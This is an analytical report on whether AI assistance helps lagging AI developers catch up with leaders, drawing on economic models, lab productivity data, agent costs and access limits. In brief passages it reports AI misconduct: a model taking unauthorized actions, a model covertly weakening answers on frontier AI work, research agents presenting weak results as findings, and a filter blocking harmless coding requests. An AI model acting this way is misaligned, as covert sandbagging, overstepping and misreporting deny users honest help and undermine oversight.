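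While the AI codes worse than the strong team, only the weak team uses it, and the gap between the teams narrows on every measure. Once the AI codes better than either team, both have the same coding skill, and the strong team does more with that skill because its judgement is better.

Benzell and Myers measure inequality as a difference, which here falls from 5 to 3 and then rises to 6, more than before either team had AI. If the gap is measured as a ratio, AI in the square-root version narrows it up to a point and then stops affecting it. The ratio rises again only if judgement is harder to replace, and in this example it never quite gets back to 2.25. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for how well code substitutes for human effort suggests that the last column is closer to real software work.

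Benzell and Myers think this explains why most experiments so far have found that AI narrows skill gaps. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and the AI in those experiments was better than the weakest workers but not the best. They think the effect could reverse as AI overtakes the best workers too.

The outcome is different if the team that codes better has worse judgement. Suppose a leading developer has a skill of 16 at coding and 4 at judgement, while a lagging one has 4 at coding and 9 at judgement. The leader produces 8 and the lagging developer produces 6. An AI that codes at 16 raises the lagging developer to 12 and leaves the leader at 8, so the lagging developer overtakes. An AI that only supplies judgement, at a level of 9, instead raises the leader to 12 and leaves the lagging developer at 6.

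A lagging developer needs to know what it is worse at. Benzell and Myers find that Americans' mathematical and verbal test scores have an overall correlation of 0.61, and that the correlation is positive in every industry and occupation they examined. But they also show that skills can trade off inside a firm, because if it hires people of similar overall ability, those who are weaker at one task will tend to be stronger at another. Neither finding shows whether AI developers with the best engineers also have the best judgement.

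The model also assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this assumption fails in some experiments, including those with the consultants and the Kenyan business owners.

### AI that advises and AI that does the work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents a model in which AI's effect depends on whether it only advises or also works independently. People in the model differ in how hard a problem they can solve. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to experts, whose time is limited.

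An AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because it answers their questions without competing for their work. If it can also work independently, it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can put agents on routine work and step in only when the agents get stuck.

AI agents that work independently harm the least knowledgeable people if the agents are weak, because they compete with those people for routine work. The best experts also turn to supervising agents, so the people who remain in routine work get help from less knowledgeable colleagues. Sufficiently capable agents benefit the least knowledgeable by solving their hard problems at low cost. People who know about as much as the agent always lose, because it can replace them exactly. If AI can solve everything that the best human can, the most knowledgeable people lose as well.

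Ide and Talamàs note that the studies in which AI narrowed skill gaps tested AI that advised people, and that those results may not carry over to AI that works independently, such as research agents.

But the model is about wages in an economy where any firm can hire anyone, not about rival research teams. It also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with people's time. An AI company may have to split its chips between agents and experiments, so an expert may not get as many agents as they could supervise.

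### When AI supplies the judgement too

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much human skill would matter with better agents. Suppose an agent attempts one problem a day, and each problem it can't solve takes half a day of an expert's time. If agents solve 42.5% of problems on their own, one expert can supervise about 3.5 of them. An expert who can solve 95% of problems then gets 3.3 solved a day, 1.8 more than the agents would solve alone.

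Now suppose the agents solve 85% of problems on their own. The expert can supervise about 13 of them, and together they solve 12.7 problems a day, only 1.3 more than the agents would solve alone. The expert's contribution has fallen from 55% of the total to about 11%. A less skilled expert, who can solve 88% of problems, would reach 11.7 a day with the same agents. Twice as many agents with no expert would solve 22.7.

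That calculation counts every problem equally, which probably makes human skill look less important than it is. Agents can't solve 15% of the problems. The better expert solves two-thirds of those and the less skilled one only a fifth, so skill matters more if progress at the frontier depends on them.

The selection model gives a similar result if the AI chooses the experiments as well as proposing them. An AI that spots good experiments 80% of the time would raise the weaker team from 0.6 good results to 1.6, while the stronger team would gain nothing. If the AI were right 95% of the time, both teams would get 1.9 good results, however good their own judgement was. A team with compute for only one run would get about half as many good results.

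AI judgement should therefore help weaker teams first, as AI coding does, if both teams have the same AI. If the leader's AI spots good experiments 95% of the time and the lagging developer's only 60%, the leader still has an advantage, but it now comes from its AI instead of its researchers.

In Benzell and Myers's model, inequality disappears once AI surpasses everyone at every task. In the coding example, suppose the AI has a skill of 36 at coding and then reaches 6.25 at judging. The two teams would produce 18 and 15, a ratio of 1.2. If the AI's judging skill reached 9, both would produce 18. But the model leaves out compute, and Benzell and Myers caution that inequality would remain if any task were still done by humans.

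Meng and Chen model what happens to firms when differences in skill matter less. They assume that as AI improves, a firm's output depends more on its data, computing power and organisation. In their fitted model, a firm with ten times as much of these assets as a rival initially earns about twice the rival's profits, rising to about five times as AI improves. These are rough figures for ordinary firms, not AI developers. One of the inputs, the four largest firms' share of revenue, comes from research published in 2020, before today's AI assistants existed.

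Meng and Chen add that these assets matter more only if producing with AI takes more capital than producing without it, and that cheap open models could reverse this. That would help firms that only use AI more than firms that build it. A lagging developer could get research ideas, code and even its choice of experiments from an open model, but it would still need chips to run the experiments.

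## What has been measured inside AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how AI is changing their own research. These figures come closer to frontier research than any of the workplace experiments, but they are averages for a whole staff or measures of one company's overall progress. None compares stronger researchers with weaker ones, or a leading developer's gains from AI with a lagging developer's. They give only indirect evidence about whether lagging teams can catch up, by showing which tasks agents finish alone and roughly how much AI helps.

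### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure how often its agents succeed, the company had another AI agent classify researchers' sessions. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

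OpenAI published a second report in November, giving success rates for work that agents did without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

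OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. The method in the September report may also overstate how well agents do, because outcomes are easier to establish when a program either runs or doesn't than when the result is open to argument, and agents probably do better on the first kind of task.

People still steer much of the work. In the six months before the September report, researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If strong researchers are better at noticing when an agent has gone wrong, they get more finished work out of it.

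That advantage shrinks as agents succeed alone more often. As an invented example, suppose a strong researcher can help an agent finish half of the tasks it would otherwise fail, and a weak one can do so for a quarter. At the agents' March success rate on the longer tasks, the strong researcher finishes about 57% of them and the weak one 35%, a ratio of 1.6. At October's rate, they finish 68% and 51%, a ratio of 1.3. The calculation assumes that researchers don't give better agents harder tasks.

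Success also varies widely by task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of writing code that runs finished models for users. A team in which nobody has managed a large training run could therefore hand most of the monitoring to an agent. It would still need engineers who can write fast, reliable code for running models and can tell which quarter of the agent's attempts worked. So AI help with building may favour weaker teams less consistently than the programming trials suggest.

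The monitoring figure is an average, so it may give a routine crash as much weight as a rare fault that ruins weeks of training. An experienced team's advantage probably lies mostly in dealing with the rare faults.

OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for less help. The company found that the daily number of new posts in one of its main internal technical support channels fell during 2026. As far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This suggests that skill gaps inside the company are narrowing, since inexperienced staff presumably ask the most questions.

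However, OpenAI doesn't report who stopped asking questions, and the experts who used to answer them also save time. If a newcomer would have waited two hours for an answer that takes an expert 20 minutes to write, an agent that answers at once would save the newcomer two hours. But an expert who used to answer nine such questions a day would save three hours.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data starting in January 2025. OpenAI's compute also grew greatly over that period, so agents may not explain much of the increase. An episode that month suggests that chips were limiting researchers. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on these models fell by 59%, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the decline.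 Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as the compute view predicts, though any company would try to keep expensive chips busy, even with less valuable work.

OpenAI groups its researchers by how much they use agents rather than by skill. In October, researchers at the 90th percentile used agents almost ten times as much per day as the median researcher. Usage is a poor guide to research skill, because heavy users could be excellent researchers running a dozen projects at once or weaker ones who need more attempts. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as "researchers", which makes usage an even poorer guide.

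### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily make models improve faster. METR tried to measure the pace of improvement directly at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

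METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

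The acceleration is hard to see from outside AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same pace. That conclusion is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw early signs that this might come soon.

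Outsiders can't check the 80% guess because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, a lagging developer with access to the same models would still lack something useful, perhaps knowledge of which training tasks agents do well. But companies have other reasons to keep such details private, and outsiders can't judge how much a competitor would learn from them.

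METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

Anthropic seems to have publicly understated how much AI has sped up its research. In August, the company wrote in a public report that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of that report called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning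 threshold.

METR's assessment doesn't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from lagging developers, because it covers only Anthropic. Suppose a competitor has been improving as fast as Anthropic but is a year behind. If AI doubles only Anthropic's pace, the capability gap grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. If AI doubles both companies' pace, the capability gap stays the same and the competitor's lag eventually falls to six months.

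### How much faster researchers work

The models' progress depends on compute as well as people, so the researchers must have sped up by more than that progress did. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of training methods. AI assistance speeds up only the improvement of methods. To double the overall rate of progress, methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, as in the square-root model, labour has to grow to 4 to 9 times its previous level, the square of the 2 to 3 times speedup.

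Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is fast. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers today need a speed-up of around ten times, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value AI much less. The company asked them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By the compute answer, agents are worth about as much as 43% more compute, while a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 900% more to catch up. The question was hypothetical, though, and researchers who really had to give up 30% of their compute might answer differently.

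METR (2026) surveyed a broader group, asking 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed their work. They included 71 researchers, 87 software engineers and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked about the speed of work and its value separately, because people also use AI for extras that matter little. The median participant reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

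METR warns that such answers may not reflect reality. In its trial of open-source programmers in early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and is confident that both overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

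AI companies' own surveys have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic later described a fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

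The estimates differ partly because they measure different things at different times.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Value of technical workers' output, by their own account | 1.4 to 2 times |
| METR, early 2026 | Speed of technical workers, by their own account | 3 times |
| Kwa, mid-2026 | Speed of Anthropic's researchers, inferred from code output | More than 2 times |
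| EconoTimes, autumn 2026 | Headcount OpenAI's researchers would trade for agents | About 1.7 times |
| Cotra, autumn 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's researchers, inferred from benchmark progress | About 10 times |

Whether AI could make up for a lack of chips depends on the size of the gain. In the square-root model, a tenfold gain in labour raises output as much as ten times the compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match its research output if it alone got Cotra's tenfold speed-up. With a gain of 1.7 times, it would reach only about 41% of the leader's output. But the leader uses agents too, so catching up depends on the difference between the two developers' gains, which none of these estimates measures.

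METR's survey comes closest to comparing people by skill. People who used AI more, or had more experience with AI tools, reported larger gains in value. That fits Anand and Idan's finding that skill with AI matters more than knowledge of the subject, but it could also be because people who find AI useful use it more. METR didn't measure participants' research ability. They had been programming for 12 years on average, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners.

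Adding a question about seniority wouldn't solve this. Juniors are probably worse than seniors at noticing when an agent's work is wrong, so they may overestimate their gains by a larger factor. Self-reports could then show the skill gap narrowing when it isn't.

### Agents on open research questions

Agents have improved fastest where success is easy to measure. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

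AI agents did much worse at open-ended research in a test published in August. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. Each had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

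The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also spent less than half their budget for model use, although they could see how much was left and the researchers had encouraged them to spend it.

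AI reviewers caught many of the problems that the authors later raised, and never recommended accepting either paper. But the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text, although they needed to design better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. But the sample was only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI had written the work they were grading and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these failures may already be less common.

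The results suggest that AI can supply more of the judgement a research team needs than the final scores imply. A weak team could get sensible ideas and sound criticism from these models. It would still have to recognise when a criticism was serious enough to abandon a week's work, and experienced researchers are probably better at that. Nobody worked alongside the agents, so the test can't show how much a strong researcher would have improved the papers, or whether a weak one would have improved them at all.

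### A trial that would compare researchers by skill

None of these sources reports a trial that randomly assigned AI help to machine-learning researchers grouped by skill. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies run randomised trials comparing human and AI work, partly to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A similar trial could measure which researchers gain most from AI help.

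A study of whether AI narrows skill gaps would recruit researchers of varied ability and have each do several tasks without AI, since one task would be a poor guide to skill, as it was for the consultants. Graders would score the work without knowing who had done it. The organisers would use these scores to sort people into a stronger and a weaker half, then set the scores aside and measure gains only on new tasks. Otherwise, they could mistake a recovery from a bad day for a benefit of AI.

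The tasks should include both building and choosing. In a building task, participants might write the code for a new training method. Hidden tests would check that the code runs and look for mistakes that don't trigger an error message, such as test questions leaking into the training data.

To test how well people choose between research ideas, organisers could give each person 20 proposals for improving a model and enough compute to try four of them on a small scale. Each person would then recommend one for a large training run. The organisers would already have run all 20 at full size, so they could score the recommendation by how much that proposal improved the model. The proposals would have to be unpublished, like the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' test, so that neither people nor agents could look up the answers.

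Scoring research choices by their real results is expensive but much more reliable than asking reviewers. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI might also be good at choosing between research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI models predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

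For each task, the organisers would randomly decide whether the person could use AI. Everyone would get the same compute for experiments and the same inference budget for agents, because otherwise a participant who ran twice as many experiments would look more skilled. The organisers could also test the compute view by giving people ten times the compute on some randomly chosen tasks. If weak researchers with ten times the compute beat strong ones without it, skill gaps would matter less to the competition between developers.

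A study could test whether people keep the gains they make with AI by letting a random half of participants use it on 15 of every 20 tasks and the rest on five. After three months, everyone would do a final set of tasks without AI. If weaker researchers who had used AI often did better on that set than similar researchers who had used it rarely, a lagging developer could expect to keep some of the benefit after losing access. If they did worse, AI would have narrowed the gap in output but widened the gap in skill.

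A trial like this would need about 85 researchers, each doing 20 tasks of each kind, if results on similar tasks vary by about 50% and people's true gains from AI vary by about 20%. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting an 18% fall in the ratio between the stronger and weaker halves, which is the low end of what the workplace studies imply. If each task took four hours and the organisers paid the $150 an hour that METR originally offered programmers, pay would cost about $2 million. Running the proposals at full size could easily cost more.

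Recruiting programmers for such a trial would be harder than funding it. METR's second trial lost programmers who refused to work without AI, and those who took part withheld some of their tasks. If the organisers assigned the tasks, participants couldn't withhold any, but programmers could still refuse to join. Fewer would probably refuse if the trial compared a current AI agent with one from a year earlier, instead of with no AI. That comparison would also better match the situation of a lagging developer, which usually has some AI help already and wants to know what better help would add.

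Even this trial would measure individuals, while a lagging developer needs to know how AI assistance affects teams. An AI company could partly answer this with its own records. OpenAI already classifies whether its researchers' agents succeed. If a company gave a new model to some teams a few weeks before others, it could compare what junior and senior staff gained, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with customer-support workers. Publishing the result would reveal little about how the company trains its models, so Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would hardly apply.

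## Whether lagging developers get the same tools

In the workplace studies, weak and strong workers used the same assistant, but AI developers mostly don't share their tools with each other. A leading developer can give its researchers a model that nobody else has, and run many more copies of it than a rival could afford to.

The workplace studies imply that AI assistance reduces the productivity ratio between stronger and weaker workers by 18% to 26%. A better tool for the leader can cancel out that reduction. If the leader's tool makes researchers 22% more productive than the lagging developer's tool does, the 18% reduction disappears (0.82 × 1.22 is about 1). A 35% advantage cancels the 26% reduction.

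### Using a model before anyone else can

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April 2026 but released no model of that class to the public until June 9, partly because it considered Mythos too good at getting around cybersecurity defences. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

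OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra models by July 20 and announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with access at first for selected organisations. These dates don't show when either company's researchers began using the new model in their own work, so their head start may have been longer or shorter than they suggest. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies now commonly release models to selected partners first.

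Suppose a leader finishes a new model every three months and uses it for two months before anyone else can. Each model makes researchers 20% more productive than the previous one. The leader then has a 20% advantage for eight months of the year, or about 13% on average. That isn't enough to cancel the levelling found in the workplace studies. If each new model added 50%, the average advantage would be about 33%, which would cancel most or all of it.

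A two-month head start is also long compared with the leads American companies have over one another. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The leader may keep some of its advantage after it releases a model. Mink points out in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that by then the leader's researchers have already learned how to assign tasks to the model and when to step in. A rival's staff could probably learn this too, but they would start later with every new model.

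Government testing could lengthen the head start. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government confidential access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The developer's own researchers could presumably use the model during that time.

### Anthropic's limits of November 2026

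On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model for research that aims to improve later ones. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

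For a lagging developer, the two limits work in opposite directions. The 14-day wait shortens Anthropic's head start. In the example with 20% gains, it would cut the average advantage from about 13% to 10%. But the pause on general release, which has no fixed end, lengthens the head start, because Anthropic's researchers can use a new model from the fifteenth day while ordinary customers must wait until the pause ends. So measures that slow Anthropic's own research may still leave its rivals with relatively worse tools.

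A 60-to-90-day wait would remove most or all of a two-month head start. The wording Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* doesn't distinguish between a model's owner and its customers, so a rival that bought access on the first day might have to wait too. If the model went on sale before the wait ended, the owner and the rival could start using it for AI research on the same day.

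Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has modelled how much such waits would slow AI research. It estimates that waiting 14 days to use each improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These projections are very uncertain, but most of the waiting time in them becomes a delay in progress, which suggests that a lagging developer would lose a lot by always getting new models late.

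### Models that hold back on AI research

Two developers can get different help from the same public model. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its 319-page system card (a document about the model's safety) disclosed that the model would, without telling users, give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that after researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make these limits visible, but did not say it would remove them.

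Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because very few of its users train large models, that could still be a large share of the requests about frontier AI development. If those requests made up 0.1% of traffic, the limits would affect three in ten of them.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Anthropic defended the limits as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

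Hidden limits would probably hurt weaker teams most. A team that had never trained a large model might follow an inefficient plan for spreading training across chips, when an experienced engineer might have noticed the problem. If the limit were visible, the team would at least know to use another tool or do the work itself.

Safeguards against hacking also mean that customers who pay for the best public model sometimes get help from a weaker one. In June, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 that more often blocked harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and sent them to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

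### What it costs to use agents as much as OpenAI does

In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The figure was $14 in late March, according to the investor Tunguz. The next table shows what a team of 100 would pay if everyone used the median amount for 250 working days.

| Date in 2026 | Median use per researcher per day | Yearly cost for 100 people |
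|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $350,000 |
| Mid-August | Just over $600 | About $15 million |
| October | $2,400 | $60 million |

At the October rate, each person's agents cost $600,000 a year, three to six times what Epoch AI estimates a junior research scientist earns at DeepSeek. The cost may soon be much higher, since agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

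Even $60 million is too low an estimate of AI use by 100 OpenAI researchers, because some use far more than the median. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used about $23,000 worth a day. If ten of the 100 used that much, they alone would account for $57.5 million a year. The next forty, who each use at least the median amount, would add at least $24 million.

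But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices when its own researchers use its models. It pays only for the chips and electricity that run them, while list prices normally also cover some of the development cost and a profit. Mink notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed what running the models costs. If it were 40% of the list price, OpenAI would spend $24 million on agents that cost a customer $60 million. Monitoring the agents, which OpenAI estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as running them, would add roughly $5 million.

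The lagging developer's other $36 million would go to the leader, which could spend it on more chips.

The owner's advantage is smaller if chips are scarce. A chip running an agent for an OpenAI researcher can't serve a paying customer at the same time. If customers would have bought all of that capacity, using it internally costs OpenAI the revenue from those sales, which could be close to the list price.

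A lagging developer can probably get much of the benefit without matching the leader's spending. OpenAI's median use grew about 170-fold between March and October, but no estimate of the gain in research is close to that, so some of the extra use must have gone to less valuable tasks. A team with a tenth of the budget could give agents the most useful work first, if it knew which work that was.

### Who is allowed to buy

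Chinese developers can't buy the leading American models directly. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms based in China or other countries it doesn't serve. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic refused to serve China directly.

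However, Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, and doesn't apply the same restrictions. In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mainly to use these models. In June, ByteDance was already on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, according to Constantin.

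At OpenAI's median rate, $500 million would pay for a year of agent use by about 830 researchers. But ByteDance may want the models mostly for its products, and the reports don't cover how much its researchers would use them.

Buying access this way also lets a company use chips it doesn't own. ByteDance has had trouble getting more of its own. Banks have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). If its agents run in Microsoft's data centres, ByteDance can keep more of its own chips for experiments.

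OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese firms distil its models, though ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, 2026). The Azure route may not last. American lawmakers have asked Microsoft for a briefing on its reported talks with ByteDance (CNA, *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*, 2026).

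American developers can lose access too. They lost Fable 5 under the June 2026 order against foreign nationals because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this on June 26, but Fable 5's users had to wait until July 1.

### Open-weight models and last year's capability

No provider can switch off an open-weight model that a team has downloaded and runs on its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot published in November 2026, is one of the strongest open-weight models. A lagging developer can adapt such a model to its own code and use it for AI research without revealing its plans to a rival. But running the model takes up chips that the developer could use for experiments, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed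 ones.

The price of older capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, it estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If the same held for research agents, the help that cost $60 million in October 2026 would cost about $4.6 million a year later. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford the same quantity of the leader's current agents in about eleven months.

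Prices for research agents may fall more slowly than prices for answering benchmark questions, because a day of research is much more complex and Epoch AI has found that price declines differ between tasks. The leader can also buy the cheaper help, or spend the same money on better help.

Suppose last year's agents double what a researcher gets done and this year's triple it. A lagging team with no agents would get a third as much done per person as an equally skilled team at the leading developer using this year's agents, and last year's agents would raise that to two-thirds. Cheap access to the older agents would double the lagging team's output, but the leader would still have a 50% advantage from its tools, more than enough to cancel the levelling that the workplace studies imply.

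A year later, the lagging team gets the agents that triple its output. If the leader's newest agents now multiply output by 4.5, the leader's advantage is still 50%. If they multiply it by only 3.3, the advantage falls to 10%, and levelling could outweigh that advantage. So a team whose tools are always a year behind narrows the gap only if each new generation of agents adds proportionally less than the one before.

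A lagging team could also use falling prices to make more attempts at each task. At Epoch AI's rate, prices fall about 4.5-fold in seven months. If OpenAI's March and October agents originally cost the same per attempt, a team could try a task four times with the March agents for less than the price of one attempt with the October agents. The March agents succeed on 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in one attempt. If attempts were independent, their chance of at least one success in four attempts would be about 43%, above the October agents' 35% in one attempt.

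In practice, an agent that fails because it doesn't understand a problem will probably fail again. The team also has to find out which of the four attempts worked. When the team is choosing a training recipe to scale up, four different answers from an older agent may only leave it with more options to judge.

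## Whether the gap between developers has narrowed

After capable coding agents spread in late 2025, the gap between developers should have started to shrink if AI help favours weaker teams, or to grow if it favours stronger ones. If the compute view is right, the gap should depend on relative compute, so a developer that still has a tenth of the leader's compute should be about as far behind as before.

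Even if AI assistance has a levelling effect, it might be too small to see in index scores. In the square-root model, cutting the leader's advantage in labour by 18% to 26%, as the workplace studies imply, would speed up a lagging developer's research by 10% to 16% relative to the leader's. If index scores rise in proportion to research speed, a developer that gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would gain about an extra 1.5 to 2.3 points a year.

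A single release can move the gap by that much. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scores 4.5 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which widened the gap to 6.6 points. Each score has an uncertainty range about ten points wide, but the differences between models are probably more precise than that because some errors affect all the scores alike.

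### Converting points to months

A gap in points becomes a lag in months once we know how fast the leader covered those points:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the leader gained per year

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. At 14 points a year, a developer that is 14 points behind has a lag of one year. If scores rose by 28 points a year, the same gap would be a lag of six months.

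The time lag between two models depends on how fast the leader gained the points that separate them. If the leader gained the first 7 points of a 14-point gap at 14 points a year and the last 7 at 28 points a year, the lag is nine months.

When the leader speeds up, the gap in points can widen while the lag in months shrinks. Suppose a developer is 8 points behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year, a lag of about seven months. The leader then doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The table shows the gap and the lag a year later for different rates of progress by the lagging developer.

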